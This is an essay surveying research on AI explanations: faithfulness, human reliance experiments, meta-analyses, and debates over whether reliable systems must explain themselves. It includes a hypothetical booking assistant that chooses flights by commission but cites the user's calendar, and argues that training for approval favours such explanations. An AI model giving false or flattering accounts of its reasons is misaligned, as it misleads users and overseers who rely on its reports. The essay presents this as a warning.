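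Brophy's argument works better for justifying decisions than for the other uses he has in mind. Suppose a driverless bus, his example of a system that faces moral choices, brakes hard and throws a passenger to the floor. The system explains that avoiding a pedestrian mattered more than a smooth ride. If there was a pedestrian, the passenger can accept this as a good reason to brake, whatever happened inside the software. But Brophy also expects such accounts to help developers find mistakes. If the pedestrian was there but the bus braked because it mistook a shadow for a wall, the explanation would lead engineers away from the fault. He recognises part of this danger, warning that people who take such accounts for the real causes may trust a system too much and fail to notice that its aims have gone wrong.

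Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, applied the case for plausible explanations to software that identifies fake product reviews. A common way to explain the software's verdicts is to highlight the words that influenced them most, but genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, so the highlighting means little to most readers. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews and found that they looked for things such as personal experience, a coherent story and believable emotions. They then had a language model explain the software's verdicts in those terms, and asked 166 participants to rate these explanations against highlighted words. Participants rated the new explanations as more understandable, satisfying, persuasive and helpful for making decisions.

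All of these ratings came from people who couldn't see how the software had reached its verdict. The software might label a review fake because of a statistical pattern in its wording, while the explanation given is a lack of personal detail. A reader who believed this explanation would expect a detailed fake review to pass as genuine, and might be wrong. Naveed and colleagues say they want explanations that are "good enough" for users' everyday reasoning, and they acknowledge that fluent text can persuade people too much. A sensible remark about a review's lack of detail may help someone decide whether to trust that review, but they may learn nothing from it about how the software works.

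### The danger of training for satisfaction

Sreedharan and colleagues list satisfaction among the things people may require of an explanation, but warn that users can be satisfied by a misleading explanation that tells them what they want to hear. They imagine a company that is legally required to explain its automated decisions and uses GPT-3, an early language model, to generate text that its customers will probably like. They conclude that developers shouldn't let a system rely only on users' reactions to learn what kind of explanation makes them happy.

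Suppose an AI assistant chooses 80 of every 100 flights it books for you based on your calendar, and the other 20 based on the commission earned by the company that developed it. You approve when it cites your calendar and object when it cites the commission. If it always gives the real reason, you will approve of 80 explanations. If it always cites your calendar, you will approve of all 100, provided that there is always something in the calendar to cite. Training that rewards your approval will therefore favour the second policy, even if the assistant has no intention to deceive you and nobody at the company wants this result.

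The training does harm in the 20 cases where the truth would have been most useful to you. Your approval also stops being evidence that the explanations are true, because it rises as they get worse. Experiments by Foster and Keane suggest that people become less surprised once they have an explanation, even one they just made up, so their reactions are a poor guide to whether it is true.

Developers could instead reward an explanation only if it passes tests like those for the loan. They could change the cited condition to see whether the decision changes, and vary other details to see whether the explanation left out one that affects the decision. This is more expensive than collecting ratings, and a system might learn to be faithful only about the details that testers usually vary. Ratings would still help developers choose between two faithful explanations, for example if one is clearer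 or mentions fewer things the recipient already knows.

### What a false explanation can still do

A false explanation can still relieve puzzlement and protect a reputation, as Klara's did, but the recipient gains little except peace of mind. Some unfaithful explanations are more useful because they contain true information about something else. The model that added 36 and 59 described its own method falsely, but a child could learn to add from the description. An unfaithful explanation can also still persuade, as long as the recipient can check the reasons it gives.

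Prediction is much more vulnerable to false explanations. Someone who believes that the model carries digits would expect it to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, which can only happen in sums that require carrying. If the model is actually making a rough estimate, it could get other sums wrong too. Likewise, if the assistant cites your calendar but really chooses flights by commission, you might clear your mornings of meetings and still find yourself booked on the seven o'clock flight. A false explanation can predict behaviour well as long as the false reason and the real one lead to the same choice, which may be most of the time. When they lead to different choices, the prediction fails without warning. False explanations also make mistakes harder to correct, because changing the meeting time won't change the booking if the calendar never affected it.

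Commitment is a more complicated case, because people can make a false explanation come true. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Johansson, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of 140 people's answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the reversed answers. Their opinions then moved towards the false ones, and the change was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the opinions they supposedly held. These participants seem to have come to believe their explanations, whereas Klara, who invented a doctor's appointment and then made sure to attend the next meeting, kept to her story on purpose. An AI system's false explanation can come true in a similar way only if the system consults it before making later choices.

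The real reason matters most when someone has to answer for a decision. A person refused a loan needs it to challenge the refusal, and the bank needs it to correct a bad decision. Suppose the bank's software refused an applicant because of her postcode, but she believes that she only lacks collateral. She may offer a relative's house as security and apply again. The software will refuse her again, and she will have put the house at risk for nothing.

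## Whether explanations improve the work people do with AI

A true explanation doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the booking assistant tells you truthfully that it chose the seven o'clock flight because your calendar shows a meeting at nine, you may still be unable to tell whether the calendar is right. Researchers have therefore measured how explanations affect the decisions people make.

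### Appropriate reliance

People rely on an AI system appropriately when they accept its correct output and reject its incorrect output. Overreliance means accepting incorrect output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Someone who accepts everything never underrelies but overrelies whenever the system is wrong. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of as much acceptance as possible.

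Suppose you and the assistant each judge whether travellers will make tight connections between flights. You are right 70 per cent of the time and the assistant 80 per cent, and your mistakes are independent of each other. Out of 100 connections, you can expect:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 56 | 14 |
| You wrong | 24 | 6 |

At least one of you is right in 94 cases, but if you always follow the assistant, you will be right in only 80. To reach 94, you would have to side with whoever is right in all 38 cases where you disagree. Your actual result depends on how often you give way to the assistant:

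```
right answers out of 100 = 70 + 24a - 14w

a = share of the 24 cases in which you accept its right answer
w = share of the 14 cases in which you accept its wrong answer
```

If you would get 70 questions right alone and the assistant would get 80, there might be 24 disagreements in which it is right and 14 in which you are. If you accept its answer in half of each group, you get 70 + 12 − 7 = 75 right. An explanation that makes every answer sound more convincing might raise both rates to 75 per cent, and you would then get 77.5 right. You would be no better at spotting the assistant's mistakes, and you would still score lower than if you copied all its answers. If the explanation instead leads you to accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones in these disagreements, you get 86. You can only get past 80 if you accept right answers more often than wrong ones,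 so the explanation has to help you tell them apart.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report very similar numbers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their experiment, 46 doctors in dermatology gave 736 answers to medical questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. They were right 70.8 per cent of the time alone and 82.6 per cent with the model's help. This is a large improvement, but the study's counts imply that the model was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have done better by copying it. The counts also imply that the model or the unaided doctor was right in 94 per cent of cases.

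Overreliance on AI is hard to measure because someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have given the same answer without the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI system. When the system displayed a wrong diagnosis, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of 120 cases. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the system, so a right diagnosis became a wrong one in only 12.

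Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mistake in relying on AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. By the first standard, following the assistant was a mistake whenever its answer was wrong; by the second, it was a mistake only if it was unreasonable given what you knew. Accepting the judgment of an assistant that is right more often than you are can be a good strategy even when its answer turns out to be wrong.

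### Explanations from language models

Language models usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked. These details explain why the answer is supposed to be right, which may not be how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such details affect people. They gave 308 participants hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, together with a language model's answers. Half of these answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants agreed with the model this often:

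| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted many wrong answers even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The figures imply that, across all the questions, participants were right 44.5 per cent of the time with only the answer, 47.7 per cent with an explanation and 52.6 per cent with sources.

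Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the model was wrong, 65 per cent were likely to ask one if it gave only its answer, compared with 28 per cent if it added an explanation. We would expect this if explanations relieve puzzlement, but here a further question might have exposed the mistake.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click.

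In another experiment, explanations made people rely on AI more without making them more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

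Participants who saw neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who saw none, but no group was significantly more accurate than another. Most of the extra reliance was in cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people's decisions but did not lead them to follow the model more than the neutral ones did, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

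### Averages over many experiments

The same pattern appeared before language models became common. In an influential 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They did better with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

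Other experiments have found that explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed data from an earlier study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI system's help. All three kinds of explanation in that study improved the participants' decisions.

Meta-analyses combine the results of many such experiments. The best-known one, which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in 2024, covered 370 comparisons from 74 studies, mostly of AI that predates today's language models. The same researchers have since covered 420 papers on generative AI, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

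| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI would do alone, whichever is better. The lower row for 2026 is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI by itself.

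The 2024 analysis found that explanations didn't help people and AI together outperform whichever of them did better alone. The 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it explained itself. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes. In the example with the flight connections, an explanation that only made you more likely to accept the assistant's answers would also raise your score, because the assistant is right more often than you are. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains.

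Explanations may help more when people find out afterwards whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies from 2024. When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. With feedback, you could learn that the assistant's judgments about connections are usually right when it mentions walking times and usually wrong when it mentions airline averages.

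No study in the set compared the same explanations with and without feedback, so this difference could also have other causes. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was correct, and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. People can't learn from feedback which explanations to distrust if explanations for right and wrong predictions look alike.

### Explanations without content

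In a famous experiment from 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues approached people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. They gave some people a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and others an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The others heard no reason. People agreed this often:

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
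| To copy 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it had no effect when the favour was larger. This suggests that people paid more attention to the content of the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype app that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw explanations that conveyed no information. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. Each group had about ten people, so this is only weak evidence that the effect extends from people to machines.

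A larger experiment on fact-checking offers some indirect evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. One group saw explanations of the verdict, and another saw explanations of the system's uncertainty. A control group saw an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and how certain the system was. Its members still rated it 4.7 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.1 for explanations of the verdict, and said they had used it in about a third of their decisions.

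However, people given empty explanations still checked the evidence. All participants could open two documents the system had used, and the control group opened both 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the groups with real explanations. A real explanation may have told people enough to decide, or it may have led some to stop reading too soon. People accepted wrong verdicts about equally often in all three groups, so it did little harm in this experiment.

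### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An explanation does more damage when it makes a wrong answer look right. In 2025, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had people judge news headlines with help from an AI system that sometimes gave deceptive explanations. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also misled people more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did, though this effect was weaker when the reasoning was logically invalid.

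Explanations can be wrong without anyone intending it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI system made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of its advice didn't solve the problem. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more willing to agree with diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

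The dermatology experiment shows how sources can mislead experts. Doctors rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where exactly one of the two had been right at first:

| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

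When doctors thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer about two thirds of the time. Following the model in such cases was still a good strategy, because it was right on 93 per cent of questions when its sources seemed to support its answer, against 66 per cent when they didn't. The experiment had no group that saw the model's answers without sources, so it can't show how much the sources contributed. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may also have been quicker to see support for it.

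*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such errors are hard to catch. A doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation matches her mental model, even though the AI system's model differs from hers.

People do notice some bad explanations. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it didn't. A company could therefore make its system more misleading by removing contradictions from explanations without correcting the answers.

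### Explanations that make answers easier to check

Fok and Weld account for these mixed results by arguing that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this theory, making the system's reasoning understandable is not enough. If the assistant says you will make your connection because both flights use gates in the same hall, you can check this on an airport map. If it says that its model gives a high weight to the airline's past performance, you may understand the explanation and still not know whether you will make the connection.

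The clearest support comes from maze experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which could explain its answer by highlighting a route. These explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes, where following a highlighted route was much easier than solving the maze. On easy mazes, people could check the answer without them. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied on the AI more carefully when they could earn more money for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

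Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found different effects in two kinds of reasoning task. One used visual puzzles in which people work out which picture completes a pattern. The other used LSAT questions. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 60 per cent of the time in both tasks, and put 20 people in each group:

| What people saw | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
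|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% right | not tested |
| AI's answer, with or without other help | 53.5–60.5% right | see below |
| AI's answer only | no clear difference from other kinds of help | 48.5% right |
| AI's answer and a language model's explanation | no clear difference from other kinds of help | 72.5% right |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% right |

In the visual task, seeing the AI's answer made people much more accurate, but adding an explanation in words made no measurable further difference. In an earlier experiment with similar puzzles, 27 people became more confident but not more accurate after reading or seeing an explanation. In the LSAT task, people who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. Compared with people who saw only its answers, they accepted more of the right ones (89 per cent against 63) and corrected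 more of the wrong ones (48 per cent against 28).

This fits the checking theory, because a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but still has to match a description of a picture puzzle against the shapes. The LSAT result needs repeating with more people, though, and Cohen and colleagues give exactly the same test statistic for two different measures, which suggests that at least one is wrong. The expert explanations, which came from Bansal's earlier study, were much less useful than the language model's, so the task has to be checkable and the explanation has to make checking it easier.

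The theory also explains why explanations helped people so little when they predicted incomes and exam results. An explanation can show that a student has missed few classes, but the participant can already see that and still can't check whether the student will pass. Fok and Weld think that in most tasks people can't easily verify the AI's answer, whatever kind of explanation they receive.

The theory could become circular if researchers judged how easy an answer was to check by whether the explanation had improved people's decisions. They could avoid this by measuring ease of checking separately. For example, they could ask one group to verify answers with and without explanations, record how long people take and how often they succeed, and use the results to predict which explanations will improve another group's decisions.

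An explanation can help you check an AI system's answer without being faithful to how the system reached it. A route through a maze shows that an exit is reachable even if the system found the exit by guessing. But such an explanation may not help you predict the system's next answer. You could use an airport map to confirm that you will make today's connection without learning that the assistant ignores passport queues, which will matter on your next trip.

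### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller, whose survey brought much of this psychology into AI research, proposed a different approach in 2023. He thinks explainable AI has put too much effort into defending recommendations. Under what he calls evaluative AI, a system presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, and the person weighs it. The assistant would tell you that the seven o'clock flight allows a conversation at nine but means getting up at four, and that the ten o'clock flight is cheaper but arrives after that conversation. If you then asked about the train, the assistant would look for evidence about that too.

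Miller's proposal is meant to keep people thinking about the decision. When a system gives its recommendation first, people can accept it without considering the alternatives, and an explanation that supports only the recommendation won't help them think of any. Evidence against an option also gives them something to check when the system would have wrongly recommended it.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested other ways of making people think. They asked 199 people to improve meals by replacing an ingredient high in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. All three designs, which the researchers called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance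 most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't. A company that picks the design its users like best could therefore pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

The fact-checking experiment suggests that people will use evidence if it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one of them. Participants said they had relied on the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than on any other information. But the system also gave a verdict, so the experiment doesn't test Miller's idea of leaving the recommendation out.

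Leaving out the recommendation is a disadvantage when the system is much better at the task than the person. People solved a quarter of the visual puzzles alone and more than half when they saw the AI's answers. Evidence about each option might not have helped them as much. A system that selects evidence can also steer people without recommending anything, for example by finding five drawbacks of the train and one of the plane. Miller's approach seems best suited to decisions that depend on the person's priorities, such as how much sleep they would give up to talk with a client, and to those where the person knows things the system doesn't.

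### Working together over time

Most of this evidence concerns advice on single decisions, where someone accepts or rejects an answer and moves on to an unrelated case. In continuing teamwork, two parties act at the same time or take turns, and each has to anticipate the other. Knowing that a colleague is walking to the printer, for example, can keep you from getting in her way. An explanation might therefore help a team even if it doesn't help anyone spot a wrong answer.

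Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested this with Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two players share a cramped kitchen and score points by making and serving soup. One part of the AI player repeatedly chose a small task, such as picking up an onion, and another controlled the movements needed to do it. The researchers turned the chosen tasks into announcements, such as that the AI player was going to fetch a dish, so the announcements came from the process that controlled its behaviour. To avoid constant announcements, the AI player spoke only at certain moments, for instance when the human was in its way, and at most once every six seconds.

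Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, each played four 80-second games. Fourteen received no announcements, 14 saw them as text, and 10 heard them. Players without announcements scored 125 points on average, compared with 114 for the others. Players with announcements improved faster from game to game, by 9.3 points compared with 4.6. Both differences could be due to chance, and with so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

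The clearest result was in how strong a bond players felt with the agent as a teammate. On a seven-point scale, players who heard announcements rated the bond 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none. One player complained that the agent kept saying it would do one thing and then did another. Because the agent chose its task again at every moment, an announcement could be out of date a second after it was made. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a spoken announcement sounds like a commitment, which this agent couldn't keep. The artificial voice may also have put people off, and some players in the text group didn't notice the announcements until late in the experiment.

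Earlier studies of teamwork also had mixed results. In 2021, Rohan Paleja and colleagues had people work with an AI assistant in the building game Minecraft. Novices did better when it told them what it was doing, but a full diagram of its decision rules didn't help them. Experts did worse with explanations, perhaps because the explanations interrupted a routine that already worked. In another study, people liked a teammate that volunteered information, but found too many messages distracting, especially after they had learned to work together.

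This fits the expectation that people need fewer explanations as they get to know a partner. It also suggests that a team should get explanations early and when something changes, such as when the assistant starts using a new source for meeting times. When an agent gives advice, a designer can ask whether the explanation helps someone check the answer, but when it works as part of a team, it is better to ask whether people can predict what it will do next and adjust their plans in time.

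Teams can also avoid some of the difficulty by dividing the work. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, including when those results were compared with the better of the two working alone. If the assistant finds every flight that arrives in time and you choose among them, you don't have to judge its recommendation, but you still need to know what it counted as arriving in time. This finding is also only a correlation, and researchers may have divided the work in tasks that were easy to divide.

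Participants also worked with the assistant for only five minutes in a virtual kitchen. To learn how explanations affect people's work over months, researchers would have to follow the same people over many tasks, change how the assistant works partway through, and compare how quickly people with and without explanations notice the change.

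## The argument that reliable systems need not explain themselves

If explanations often fail to improve people's decisions, perhaps you could do without them. You would choose a booking assistant that is nearly always right and take whatever flights it books. Several philosophers have defended something like this, mostly for AI in medicine. Their reasons differ, but the general argument goes like this:

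1. What matters about an AI system's output is whether it is right.
2. Testing or proof can show that a system is right, or right often enough, without showing how it works.
3. Explanations take effort to produce and read, and can introduce errors of their own.
4. So a system that has passed its tests doesn't need to explain itself.

The experiments on reliance give the third premise some support, since explanations often made people more willing to accept wrong answers. But this could be a reason to give fewer or better explanations rather than none. The argument depends mostly on the first two premises, which, if true, make explanations unnecessary even when they have no drawbacks.

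### Four cases against requiring explanations

In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) reviews four papers that oppose a general requirement for AI to be explainable, and finds gaps in all of them.

Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors often can't explain their treatments either. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories about why a treatment should work. London concludes that doctors should choose treatments that have worked in randomised trials, and choose algorithms the same way.

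Buijsman objects that this compares the AI system to the pill, when its job is closer to the doctor's. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it to this patient, for instance because it helped others with similar symptoms, and a colleague can dispute that reason. Buijsman admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because we may trust doctors for their record rather than their reasons.

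Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say why the process is reliable. You are justified in believing there is a tree in front of you even if you don't know how eyes work. Similarly, Durán and Jongsma think a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm that nobody understands.

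They add that tools for explaining algorithms lead to a regress. Suppose a program draws a heat map meant to show which parts of a scan led an algorithm to its diagnosis. You have no reason to believe the map unless you know the program describes the algorithm correctly. If you need another program to check that, you will need a third to check the second.

Buijsman replies that the regress can stop. Some tools produce modest but correct claims, such as that a certain small change to the input would change the output. Anyone with access to the algorithm can check such a claim by making the change, as the bank could with the applicant's collateral. He grants that such tools don't make the algorithm transparent. A heat map may correctly show that one area of a scan mattered but not why.

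Scott Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. You don't have to explain why you want Chinese food for dinner, but you do have to explain why you hit someone. Nobody minded that AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, couldn't explain its moves, because the moves couldn't hurt anyone.

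Robbins argues that when a decision can hurt people, an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable. But if people already know that, he says, engineers can program those considerations into ordinary software and don't need machine learning. Buijsman thinks this is plainly false, because people can judge reasons that they couldn't turn into rules. For example, you can tell whether someone drives well without being able to write down how to drive. You would also know that a commission is a bad reason for the assistant to choose a flight, even if you couldn't write a rule for weighing your sleep against a conversation with a client.

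Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), asks what people want explanations for, and argues that they can usually get it in some other way:

| Purpose | Krishnan's alternative | Buijsman's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Evidence that the system is reliable | This doesn't tell you which individual outputs to trust |
| Preventing discrimination | Checking outcomes and training data | This may work, but could miss problems that an explanation would reveal |
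| Settling disagreements between people and AI | Finding out what information each side used | Both sides may use the same information and still disagree |

Krishnan accepts that scientists may need to understand a system to make discoveries with it, and that the public may reject systems nobody understands. Buijsman adds contestability, accountability and the correction of faults to her list of purposes. He acknowledges that his replies don't prove that any particular system must be explainable. Whether it must be depends on the stakes, and on how well people catch mistakes with and without explanations.

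Krishnan's paper is the hardest of the four to answer in general, because you have to compare explanations with the alternatives for each purpose. The alternatives often work better for catching wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, for example, links to sources helped people more than explanations did. A substitute is harder to find when you disagree with the assistant. If you both know that the client can talk at nine and you would still have chosen the ten o'clock flight, a list of the information the assistant used won't show whether it overlooked your need for sleep or gave it little weight.

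### Whether people face a lower standard

John Zerilli and colleagues point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people's decisions are opaque too. Nobody can inspect the process in a judge's brain that led to a sentence, and people sometimes sincerely give false reasons for what they did. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics demand too much of AI because they overestimate how transparent people are.

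Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means making sense of behaviour by treating whoever produced it as having beliefs and aims. When your colleague explains a decision by saying she wanted to see the client at nine, you don't ask how her neurons produced it. Zerilli and colleagues think people should accept the same kind of explanation from AI systems and shouldn't insist on an account of their inner workings.

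This argument doesn't support the conclusion that reliable systems needn't explain themselves. If AI should meet the same standard as people, the assistant should be able to give a reason for the early flight whenever your colleague would have to, though it wouldn't have to give you a diagram of its network.

One reply is that people already know a lot about how other people fail. You know that a tired colleague may misread a departure time, and that someone who plans complicated trips well is unlikely to confuse morning with evening. A short explanation from them is enough because you can fill in the rest. But that experience is a poor guide to an AI system that can solve a difficult scheduling problem and then misread a simple picture of a timetable.

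You can also question your colleague, and she has something to lose if you catch her lying. An assistant can answer questions too, but its answers may not describe what produced the booking, and only the company can be penalised for a false answer. The software may also repeat one mistake for thousands of travellers, whereas your colleague's bad habits affect only the people she books for.

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They argue that some situations, including some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

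AI systems don't always need to meet a higher standard than people. People learn how a system fails by using it, and engineers can rerun a case many times with different details, which nobody can do with a colleague. A higher standard makes sense while people know less about how the system fails than about how a person would, or have weaker safeguards against its mistakes. An airline's old, well-understood pricing software might need to explain itself less than a new employee does.

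### What a good record leaves open

You need a standard for what counts as right before you can call a system reliable. If an assistant's task is to get you to meetings on time, the seven o'clock flight and the ten o'clock flight both pass. The assistant could pass this test a thousand times and still get you out of bed at four every week, because nobody told it how much you value sleep. Forbidding flights before eight would correct this without an explanation, but then you would miss the occasional client who can only talk at nine. You might have avoided that if you had known why the assistant was choosing early flights.

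A record also depends on the conditions in which the system earned it. Suppose you check 100 of the assistant's bookings:

| Type of trip | Number of trips | Correct bookings |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar is right | 97 | 97 |
| The client has changed the time by email | 3 | 1 |

The assistant is right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose that next year your clients change meetings by email more often, and this affects 30 trips in 100. If the assistant still gets a third of those right, and all of the others, its overall score falls to 80 per cent, although the assistant has not changed. You could learn what to check before each trip from its explanation, "your calendar shows a meeting at nine", but not from the 98 per cent figure.

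Krishnan's approach suggests another remedy, a warning whenever a case differs from those in the system's training or tests. Buijsman agrees that such warnings are useful, but says they can't distinguish the unusual cases a system handles sensibly from those it handles absurdly. The assistant's developers would also have to know that emails matter before they could warn you about them.

Rare errors are difficult to rule out by testing. If a system fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is:

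```
(1 − p)^n

This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p:
p = 1 in 100       ->  about 300 tests
p = 1 in 10,000    ->  about 30,000 tests
```

You would need to test the assistant on about 30,000 trips like those it will really book, without a failure, to be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 trips. An explanation can sometimes reveal a fault before it causes a failure. If the assistant books the right flight but says it took the meeting time from last year's calendar, you have found a problem that a test of the booking would have missed.

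A single round of tests also may not reveal how consistent a system is. Suppose two assistants each get 97 of 100 bookings right, but the first always fails on the same three requests, while the second has a 3 per cent chance of failing on any request. If you give each of them every request five times, the first will get the same 97 right every time, but the second will get only about 86 requests right all five times, because 0.97⁵ is about 0.86.

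You can learn which three requests the first assistant can't handle and make those bookings yourself. The second may book a trip correctly in testing and get the same request wrong tomorrow. Errors in simple tasks are also easy to miss. You would probably double-check an itinerary with four connections, but not whether the assistant had read the date correctly.

The second assistant's explanations may be no more consistent than its bookings, so asking for them might not help. It is often better to check each output independently. In mathematics, computers can do this with near certainty.

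### A proof that nobody could read

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians care because the positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he published no conventional paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

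The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
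| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the statements and found that they match |
| Is every step valid? | Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof |

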